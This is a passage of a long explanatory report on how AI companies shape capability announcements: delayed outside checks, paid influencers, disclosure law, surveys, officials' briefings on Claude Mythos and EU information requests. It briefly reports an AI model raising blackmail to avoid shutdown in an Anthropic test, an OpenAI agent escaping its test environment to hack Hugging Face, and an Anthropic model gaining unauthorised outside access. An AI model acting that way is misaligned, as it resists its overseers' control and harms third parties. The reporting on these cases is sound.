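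The August statement could be true and still make the danger seem further away, much as the comparison in OpenAI's GPT-4o post was accurate but misleading. Only someone who had seen both versions could notice this, and the public did not learn of it until 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

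METR's restricted access was much better for the public than no access, but it would have been much less useful if Anthropic could have blocked METR's conclusions as well as the evidence.

### Why some claims took months to check

Outsiders found problems within days when they had the model or the proofs, but took months when they first needed a company's permission or its private data. As with close-hold embargoes in science, the important restriction was on who could examine the claim. A fixed publication time explains little of the difference in speed.

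Some claims also took longer to check partly because they were harder to test. In the faster cases, people tested whether GPT-5 suited their work or whether a proof was correct. The slower cases involved harder questions about a model's ability to find unknown flaws or the speed of a company's research. After eleven weeks with internal data, METR could narrow its estimate for Anthropic only to a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. Opening access to everyone would answer some questions sooner, but these would still be difficult.

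The records are also likely to make correction look faster than it is. Suppose ten restricted launches each include a misleading claim, and outsiders expose three after an average of two months but never discover the other seven. Anyone who collects the known cases will find an average delay of two months, although most of the claims were never corrected. The records can also make restricted launches look less accurate than they are, because critics have little to write about when the claims were accurate.

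A fairer sample would have to start on launch day, before anyone knew which claims would fail. Everything-PR's 90-day check of promised launch dates worked this way. A researcher could do the same for capability claims by recording the terms of access and who could test each claim at launch, then checking at fixed intervals what those people had confirmed. The follow-up would need to exceed 90 days, since o3's second score and METR's correction of the August report would both have arrived around day 90 or later.

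## Paid commentators and company-owned media: what investigations found

Few outsiders can test a restricted model, but its maker can pay many people to praise it. Sponsored commentary does less harm when the audience knows about the payment and can allow for it. An unlabelled post looks like an independent opinion. Reporters and campaign groups have traced payments from AI companies, their political allies, and donors who fear AI. Some of these payments are public, while others came to light only because someone investigated.

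### Sponsored posts about AI products

In February 2026 the business channel CNBC reported that Google and Microsoft were paying some online creators $400,000 to $600,000 each for campaigns lasting several months (summarised in Shibu, 2026, *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000*). Each deal usually covers a series of posts or videos. For shorter campaigns, many AI brands pay up to $100,000 a post. Some creators also get travel and early access to tools. Guests at OpenAI's GPT-5 preview similarly got both a fee and access to the model.

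The largest figures come from one unnamed person whom CNBC described as familiar with the deals. Plunkett points this out in *AI Is So Inherently Popular That Companies Are Paying Influencers*, a blog post that is openly hostile to AI. Typical fees are probably much lower. The business influencer Megan Lieu told CNBC that her biggest sponsorship had been with Anthropic and that her largest contracts with any client were normally worth around $30,000.

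Other creators refuse. Jack Lepiarz, who has more than 7 million followers, rejected $20,000 to promote image-generation tools and said he would have rejected more, because he thinks AI will make it harder for ordinary people to earn a living. Refusals like his can make the posts audiences see more favourable to AI, even if every creator is honest. Suppose 50 creators like AI and 50 don't, and each makes one post about it. If sponsors then pay the 50 who like it for two more posts each, and nobody changes their mind, 150 of the 200 posts will be favourable.

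Sponsored posts of this kind mostly show everyday uses. Fortune (2025) describes videos in which Brandon Edelman, a creator with 1.7 million followers, chats with Microsoft's Copilot about dating, planning a trip and imposter syndrome. Most of the videos appeared on Copilot's own TikTok account, so viewers could easily see that Microsoft was behind them. Anyone with Copilot can ask it the same questions, so the videos' claims about its capabilities are much easier to check than claims about a restricted model.

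### A talk show that OpenAI owns

On 2 April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a live technology talk show that Jordi Hays and John Coogan host for three hours every weekday. Semafor reported that the price was in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, enough to pay for hundreds of the largest creator deals.

In a message to staff (OpenAI, 2026), Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, promised that TBPN would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions. She also wrote that the show's team would report to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and that she wanted to use the team's marketing talent outside the show. Lehane told Semafor that the purchase agreement contains the commitment to independence. Sam Altman wrote that he did not expect the hosts to "go any easier on us" (Axios, *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*, 2026).

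The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* argues that these promises contradict one another, because OpenAI pays the salaries and can replace the staff. OpenAI might never use that power, but the marketing work is harder to reconcile with independence, since a host who helps promote OpenAI's products has a reason to want them to succeed. Lehane is not neutral about AI risk, either. He blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026).

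There is little evidence on how the show has treated OpenAI since the sale. In November, Everything-PR's *TBPN Explained* (2026) still described it as a daily live show and advised public relations teams on how to pitch to it. A researcher could compare the hosts' questions about OpenAI with their questions about Anthropic and Google, before and after April. Gentle questions after the sale would not be enough to show that it had changed the coverage, because Hays may already have been gentle. He said at the time that OpenAI's openness to feedback had impressed him. The researcher should also count guests, because Semafor expected the sale to put some of them off. If rivals' executives stay away, fewer people on the show will be able to contradict OpenAI, however independent the hosts are.

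### Tracing posts that carry no label

In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* linked more than 80 accounts on X to what it called likely paid campaigns. The posts promoted articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, including some defending the sale of advanced Nvidia chips to China. The Midas Project, a campaign group critical of AI companies, publishes Model Republic and has a stake in the finding, but much of the evidence is public links that others can check.

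The method relies on how influencer marketing firms count clicks. When a reader clicks the shortened link in a post, the browser passes through an intermediate address, mycreator.studio, before reaching the article. That address contains one code for the creator and another for the campaign. Model Republic found more than 8,000 posts with such links. Most had nothing to do with AI, but at least two dozen campaigns did.

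Several facts connect mycreator.studio to Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing firm. Many of the links lead to pages whose web addresses list "urban_legend" as the source of the visit, and none lists only other sources. In 2022 WIRED identified another domain the firm used, and links from that domain also went through mycreator.studio. An archived copy of the firm's web code from December 2023 contains its contract with creators, which provides for fees when readers click, sign up or take some other action.

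This evidence makes it very likely that the links were Urban Legend's, but it is weaker evidence that each influencer was paid. The contract terms are from 2023, and because the firm pays by results, a post that nobody clicked on may have earned nothing. Someone could also have copied another person's link without being paid, although comparing the creator codes would reveal most such cases. Urban Legend declined to comment.

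The firm's clients are even harder to identify. One post, labelled as an advertisement, named Build American AI, a non-profit connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Several campaigns served Nvidia's interests, but that does not prove that Nvidia paid for them, since the Trump administration also supported the chip sales. Other campaigns attacked both Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", so the clients did not all want the same thing.

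Some of the promoted articles also appear to be advertising. Trending Politics had filed four of its five articles in these campaigns as sponsored. Upward News, which sells advertisements in the form of editorials, ran an unsigned article praising the chip sales, and Urban Legend had a link to it within two and a half hours of publication. A reader could therefore click on a paid post that looked like a personal recommendation and reach a paid article that looked independent.

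Model Republic wrote that the influencers had "likely" been paid. TechRadar's summary of the article dropped that caveat from its headline, *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* (Udinmwen, 2026). It also said that more than 80 influencers had praised exports to China, but Model Republic's count covered all the AI campaigns. Health reporters drop caveats from press releases in much the same way, and here the errors made the industry look worse.

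An earlier investigation, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026), relied on weaker evidence. It found that more than a dozen conservative influencers had written suspiciously similar posts against a bill to block sales of advanced chips to China. The posts began the day after Trump formally approved the sale of one such chip, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The influencers may have shared a script, but they also had a common reason to post that week, and unpaid supporters copy talking points too.

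WIRED obtained more direct evidence about another campaign. According to Obsolete, an employee of the marketing agency SM4 said the agency was working for Build American AI and wanted to present China's progress in AI as a serious risk to Americans. Agencies offered deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* recounts that influencers were to mention jobs, data privacy and national security. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, stressed that some posts came from left-of-centre lifestyle influencers and did not disclose the funder. The offers don't show how many influencers accepted.

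Build American AI is the sister organisation of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited money). Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, reports that Leading the Future received $125 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, its founders, and Brockman and his wife. Public First Action, which wants safety rules for AI, received $40 million from Anthropic. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the total from AI companies and leading industry figures before the 2026 midterm elections at more than $180 million.

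Much of this money goes on advertisements for and against candidates, but a small part of it would buy a lot of commentary. At $5,000 per video, $1 million pays for 200 videos. None of these investigations found Public First Action paying influencers, but they weren't well placed to detect it. Model Republic searched for the links of a single right-wing firm and would have missed a safety group that hired a different firm.

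### Donors who fear AI

Like companies, groups that worry about AI pay creators because creators already have an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that ControlAI, a British non-profit, received just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. An episode of the science programme SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million. SciShow's Hank Green did not adopt his sponsor's view. He said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", and that he had also interviewed critics of AI hype without sponsorship.

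The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in California, supports about a dozen creators and requires them to devote 60% of the content they make during the programme to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superhuman AI, had funded 30 media projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. According to the institute's *Digital Media Accelerator*, every creator it funds must disclose the support.

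Donors also pay for reporters through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places fellows in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, Time and NBC News. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that the center had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025. *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants* (Roush, 2026) lists stipends of $60,000 to $80,000 for early-career fellows and up to $110,000 for senior ones. Sixteen early-career stipends would cost about $1 million to $1.3 million, roughly as much as two of the largest creator deals that CNBC described.

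Tarbell's largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that manages the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. A Tarbell fellow who investigates OpenAI is therefore writing about a competitor of a company that Moskovitz invested in, whatever his motives for funding the fellowship.

Tarbell says that editors at the host newsroom direct the fellows' work, and people at three of the media companies said the same. Tarbell's profile on the charity jobs site Idealist, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, says it chooses people on merit, "not ideological alignment". A recruiting notice appeared on a forum for effective altruism, a movement in which many people fear AI catastrophe. The notice, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, told candidates that journalists can "drive engagement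 with specific policy proposals", which sounds more like advocacy than reporting. But the notice is a pitch to applicants and does not tell any newsroom what to publish.

One story tested these safeguards in late 2025. A Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. One of the groups in the story, the Future of Life Institute, was also a Tarbell donor. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained about the funding rather than the reporting, and that NBC then quietly added a disclosure. The firewall may have worked as Tarbell described, but the story's first readers were not told about the donor connection.

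The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. It did not compare them with articles by other AI reporters, who also write about deepfakes, energy use and chatbots that encourage self-harm. A fairer test would compare the fellows' stories with those by colleagues in the same newsroom on the same subject. Tani acknowledges that the fellows wrote some positive stories about AI and some that criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic. He still thinks editors should hesitate to accept reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. His outlet, Semafor, ended its arrangement with a fellow after several weeks.

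American non-profit newsrooms disagree about when to accept donors' money for coverage. The Jewish Journal has adopted a standard that lets donors pay for coverage of a particular topic if the newsroom keeps editorial control, which would allow the Tarbell arrangement. The public broadcaster PBS also tries to avoid the appearance of influence. In a rare case described by Columbia Journalism Review, the public television station WNET returned a foundation's gift for a news series less than three months after the series debuted, to remove any such appearance.

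AI companies also pay for newsroom posts, but for different work. In October 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft pledged $5 million in grants and $5 million in software credits to a group of American newspapers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). Each outlet got $500,000 to hire an AI specialist for two years, and OpenAI renewed its support in 2026. OpenAI's *Supporting journalism from classrooms to newsrooms* describes the specialists as engineers who make archives easier to search and help sell subscriptions. They don't write about OpenAI, so any influence would come from the newspaper's wish to keep the money, as with an advertiser.

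### What payers must disclose

Whether an American influencer must disclose a payment depends on what the post promotes. The table is based on a New York Times investigation that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates*.

| What the paid post supports | Rule |
|---|---|
| A commercial product, such as a chatbot | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires disclosure |
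| A candidate for Congress | No federal rule requires disclosure in the post |
| A candidate for state or local office | Four states require disclosure |
| A policy, such as selling chips to China | The FTC exempts political messages |

A creator paid to praise Copilot's travel tips must disclose the fee, but one paid to oppose AI regulation usually doesn't have to. Some posts are hard to classify. Praise for Nvidia's exports, for example, supports both a product and a policy.

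The Federal Election Commission, which oversees campaign money, has considered rules for social media several times without adopting any. In June 2026 Congressman Mark Takano introduced a bill to make influencers disclose payments from candidates and political committees. The bill might not cover a non-profit such as Build American AI that pays for posts about policy. Federal campaign accounts might not reveal payments to influencers either, because federal campaigns don't have to report what their contractors pay to others. Campaigns in California do, which is how reporters discovered many of the payments to influencers there.

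A disclosure also has to be where people will see it. The reporters found that seven TikTok posts for one candidate for governor of California had their disclosures in a hidden section for comments flagged as possibly offensive. TikTok bans paid political posts, and one influencer said he and the campaign had put the disclosure in the comments so that TikTok would not remove his post.

Even a clear label changes what people believe only if they notice it and trust the message less as a result. Suppose a fifth of viewers notice the label on a video about a model's safety, and that this makes them 10 percentage points less likely to believe the claim. Average belief across all viewers then falls by 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. If about half of viewers believe the claim without the label, an experiment comparing the video with and without it would need nearly 10,000 people in each group for an 80% chance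 of detecting this drop. With 400 in each group, it would probably miss the effect, and someone might wrongly conclude that viewers don't care who paid. Researchers should also ask whether people noticed the label.

### False statements, choice of topics and silence about risk

Payment might lead commentators to say false things, choose different topics or leave out a risk, and critics of sponsored commentary often don't distinguish these effects. Investigators have learned most about the choice of topics, because several sponsors wrote down what they wanted. The Frame Fellowship's 60% rule was a large change for creators who usually covered romance novels or climate change. The Future of Life Institute's priorities for September 2026 were the race to replace human workers, harm from advanced AI and the possible loss of control over it. Only three articles in the two dozen or more Urban Legend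 campaigns were cautious about AI. That figure would be more informative if we knew what the same influencers posted about AI when unpaid, since a marketing firm will naturally hire people who already agree with its clients.

The investigators did not systematically check whether sponsored posts were accurate. In one of the Copilot videos, Edelman asked whether he would still have to pay his credit card bills if he died, and Copilot answered that "debts don't disappear". That is a poor answer for anyone worried about their family, because in the United States the dead person's estate normally pays and relatives usually owe nothing. This single exchange does not show how often sponsored videos mislead.

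Creators also have a reason to exaggerate when no sponsor asks them to. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, said at a Frame event that one of them had flopped at first. It covered an Anthropic test in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised the idea of blackmail to prevent it. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video then got 10 million views. The new title gave the most alarming part of one experiment to millions of people who would never read the rest of the paper.

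There is least evidence about what paid messages leave out. A Copilot video about dating does not mention that AI could help someone make a weapon, but its creator probably would not have raised the subject unpaid either. Koltai found that the AI super PACs' advertisements often do not mention AI at all. This may help the donors avoid an unpopular subject, but it leaves out AI's benefits as well as its risks. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies do the opposite of what tobacco companies did and flood the public with talk of future dangers. If he is right, researchers should look for omissions of present harm rather than of extinction.

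A contract that forbade criticism would be direct evidence of paid silence, but the Urban Legend terms that Model Republic quotes concern only fees and tracking. Without such a contract, a researcher could count how often creators who already reviewed AI products mentioned the products' faults before and after signing with a sponsor, and compare them with creators who never signed.

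## What the public and policymakers take from announcements: surveys, experiments and interviews

Controlled announcements matter most if they change what voters believe or what officials do. Most American adults are already wary of AI. In a survey of 2,140 adults by the polling centre AP-NORC from 24 to 28 September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say too quickly (76% against 54%). About eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, while about half said this of promoting innovation (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

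A single survey cannot show whether companies' warnings caused this worry. Leaders of AI companies had called for a slowdown by September, but some of the unease is older. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 Pew Research survey in which 60% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable with AI in their own health care. This fits Amodei's claim that the distrust predates the warnings, although people can be uneasy about AI in health care without expecting a catastrophe.

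Politicians would have trouble reassuring people. In the AP-NORC survey, 31% of adults approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI. Asked which party would handle it better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans and 39% trusted neither. People may think better or worse of AI companies, or of government scientists who test models, than of politicians.

### Opinion and knowledge

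None of these questions has a correct answer. Someone who says AI is moving too fast may have read several system cards or seen one alarming headline, and the 64% includes both kinds of respondent.

To find out what people learn from announcements, researchers would have to ask them about facts. They could ask, for example, whether humans had checked all the software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model reported, which they still had not done when Anthropic published its error rate, or whether OpenAI had paid for the mathematics test on which o3 did well. The answer options should include "nobody outside the company knows yet", because that is often correct on launch day.

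Such questions would help show whether an announcement informed people or misled them, which an opinion survey can't distinguish. Suppose concern about AI rises by five points after a launch. If more people can also say what the model did in tests and what remains unknown, the announcement has informed them. If people instead become more likely to believe that somebody has verified every claim, it has misled them, even if their worry turns out to be justified.

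### Do catastrophic headlines crowd out present harms?

Critics such as Dandurand and colleagues object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants from the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 each from the United States and Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 from the United States.

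The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

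The table shows the differences in ratings between people who read the catastrophic headlines and the control group. The last column adjusts for the large number of hypotheses the researchers tested.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Difference | Significant after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
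| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing catastrophe. The difference was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, which is what we would see if 28 in every 100 readers moved up one point and the rest did not move. Even people who had just read about extinction considered present harms more likely.

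The only result that suggests distraction comes from the second experiment, where readers of the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. The third experiment did not reproduce this. The 95% confidence interval for the same effect, calculated from its published figures, is about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as 0.42 looks unlikely, at least among Americans.

People can rate every danger highly, but a legislative committee has to choose which hearing to hold. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction between individuals and institutions. It accepts that the experiments are evidence against talk of catastrophe distracting individuals from other dangers, but considers it an open question whether such talk diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

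Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines but did not vary who made the claim. To study announcements, a researcher could show everyone the same statement about a model's hacking ability and attribute it at random to the company, a government tester or an unconnected scientist. Some participants would also read an outside expert's doubts, and some would learn that the reporter had agreed not to seek outside comment. The differences between groups might well be smaller than those in the table. If ratings on a five-point scale had a standard deviation of about one point, each group would need roughly 1,600 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points.

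### What policymakers hear from companies

A company can influence a government without changing public opinion. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, before the launches that most alarmed officials this decade. The researchers asked how companies might bring about regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence produces policy that serves the industry at the public's expense.

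Experts in 15 of the interviews mentioned agenda-setting, or steering policymakers towards some problems and away from others. Lobbying and similar advocacy came up in 13, what Wei and colleagues call information management in nine, and influence through the media in seven. Information management includes withholding facts, as when OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and publicising only favourable examples of how people use AI. A former congressional staffer said companies liked to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics.

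These counts show how often experts mentioned a method, not how well it works. The interviewer had shown them a list of possible methods, which may have prompted some answers. Only two interviews were with people who had worked for Congress, and none were with employees of companies that develop general-purpose AI. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy. They also worried more about weak regulation than about rules that would shut out smaller competitors, the danger David Sacks stresses.

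When a US agency proposes a rule, anyone can send it written comments. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 possible AI rules. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence than others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. These results cast doubt on the theory that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, a tactic that came up in only one of the 17 interviews in the earlier study.

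But we would also expect a low count if companies were withholding information, because a company that keeps its test results secret has fewer documents to cite. Companies can present their evidence in private meetings instead. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. Tran and colleagues conclude only that there is little support for public comments *alone* as a means of capture.

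Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Many were attempts to shape how people talk about AI, for example by saying that regulation stifles innovation. Journalists report the influence they can see, so private briefings are probably underrepresented. The researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

### How officials learned of Claude Mythos

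According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), Anthropic said it had discussed Mythos's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with US officials before releasing the model. On 7 April, the day of the public announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of five large banks in Washington to make sure the banks were taking precautions. The head of JPMorgan Chase could not attend, but his bank was already a partner with access to Mythos.

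Other officials acted quickly. On 10 April the Bank of Canada discussed the model with the country's main lenders, and the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said Anthropic had agreed to hold back a public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Briefings continued in May, when Anthropic met technology chiefs from federal agencies on the 7th and 8th and a House committee later in the month, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026).

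Being briefed on a model is very different from having access to it. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic had briefed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American banks and power plants. A week later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA could not use the model, although the National Security Agency could. The table shows what some of the officials had to rely on in April.

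| Officials | Evidence available to them in April 2026 | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury and Federal Reserve | Anthropic had talked to US officials; no test results made public | Warned five bank chiefs |
| US Commerce Department's AI testing centre | The model, reportedly | Tested it |
| NSA | The model | Used it |
| CISA | A briefing | Had no access by 21 April |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | The model | Tested it and published the results |
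| Germany's cybersecurity agency | Talks with Anthropic | Could not test the model |

The British results, published on 13 April, six days after the announcement, are the best public evidence that a government had information beyond Anthropic's own claims. In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

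Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the test shows that Mythos can complete such an attack but not how reliably. The institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system such as a large bank's, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute did not check Anthropic's claim of thousands of unknown flaws, but it did confirm that officials had good reason to take the warning seriously.

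Nobody has published what evidence Bessent and Powell had when they called the banks to a meeting. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a commentary on Notice & Comment, a Yale law journal's site, says the meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement. Its author, a master's student in law, wants agencies to give the attending banks a confidential summary after such meetings. The summary would help the banks decide what to do, and an inspector could later compare the warning with what testers found, but the public would still not see it.

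Calling the meeting before anyone had verified the claim could still have been sensible. Suppose a bank can spend $10 million on extra checks that would prevent a $1 billion loss if the warning is right. The checks are worth the money if the warning has more than a 1% chance of being right. A new law that restricts every developer for years does far more harm if the warning is wrong, so legislators should want much better evidence than a bank needs to update its software.

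The meeting also made the claim look better supported. A reader who saw warnings from both Anthropic and the Treasury could easily count them as two independent sources, though the Treasury's warning may have depended on Anthropic's. RTÉ cited two people for its account of the bank meeting and a third for its account of Anthropic's approach to officials, but confirming those events doesn't confirm what the model can do.

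European officials had to wait longer. Of eight national cybersecurity agencies Politico contacted, only Germany's confirmed talks with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Anthropic later declined to meet members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, while OpenAI gave the European Commission access to one of its new models (IAPP, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). In late May, Commission officials were planning to visit San Francisco to ask for information and access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

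Even officials who obtain a model may not know how to use it. In June, Defense One (2026) reported that CISA's use of Mythos lacked parameters. It also reported that federal technology leaders had complained that the White House cyber office had not told them enough about how to use the model to look for flaws.

### Treating a company as an interested party

Intelligence analysts often have to use information from self-interested sources, and they have habits for handling it. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners, from fields such as cybersecurity, open-source investigation and AI safety, about how to detect an AI system that has escaped human control. A recurring theme was that analysts should treat AI companies as interested parties rather than neutral sources.

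One practitioner said that dramatic stories about AI having exceptional abilities or "going rogue" may serve commercial and investor relations purposes. The practitioner gave the example of a social network supposedly for AI agents, where people turned out to run or direct many of the accounts. Bollinger and colleagues apply the same caution to safety reports, because a company may publish accurate test results partly to look more responsible than its competitors.

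The analysts recommend treating an unverified report as a reason to investigate, then looking for technical evidence that does not come from the company. By this standard, the Mythos announcement justified asking for a test, and the British results justified somewhat more. The analysts do not recommend ignoring companies, and the same study lists the Mythos disclosure among the documents that can reveal a model's capabilities. The interviewees were not policymakers, so the study offers advice on how officials could read announcements but no evidence that they read them this way.

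### Information that governments can demand

Governments can also get information without waiting for an announcement. They can test models themselves or require developers to publish and report certain facts. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the public gets | What officials get | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | The results it decides to publish | Its full test results | Depends on companies' cooperation |
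| US testing before release | No guaranteed publication | Early access to models | Voluntary framework since June 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Reports of serious incidents and summaries of risks from internal use | In effect since January 2026 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce serious risks | Full safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports | Voluntary to sign; the EU has enforced the underlying law since August 2026 |

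Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff and had tested at least 16 models by April, according to The Decoder. It had been given access to only three frontier models before their public launch. Like METR, it depends on developers for that access, and a company can refuse, as Anthropic did in September.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets and security, but they must describe what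 kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

The law also covers models that the public cannot use. Developers must send the emergency office, normally every three months, a summary of any catastrophic risks they have found in using their own models internally. These summaries give officials information that no launch would have provided, but they may not help voters because they are confidential.

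Companies still write the reports themselves, as they do system cards. The main difference is legal liability. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for the largest developers. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a carefully worded half-truth could be hard to punish. Federal policy may also weaken such laws. Birhane and colleagues note that Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in 2025.

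The EU's code of practice requires companies to disclose more detail, but most of it goes to officials. Signatories agree to give the EU's AI Office a full report on each model that could pose serious large-scale risks, covering how they tested the model and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases. Signatories must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM have all signed. The code is voluntary because companies can comply with the EU's binding AI Act in other ways.

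The EU could not enforce these duties until August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when these powers began.

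The first test came within weeks. During the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office judged these insufficient and formally requested information about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Unlike a reporter who finds a company's account incomplete, a regulator can back its request for more information with a fine.

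That power may not extend to every model. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the two incidents. A similar problem arose with Mythos in April. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the act, told Politico that the EU had little say because Anthropic had not put the model on the European market. The EU's guidelines say that purely internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a service offered there or affects people's rights. If that interpretation is rejected, a company could limit the release of its most dangerous model and so keep it from European inspectors as well as customers. In at least one case the EU did eventually get access, as Euronews reported in September in *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

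### From an embargo to a vote

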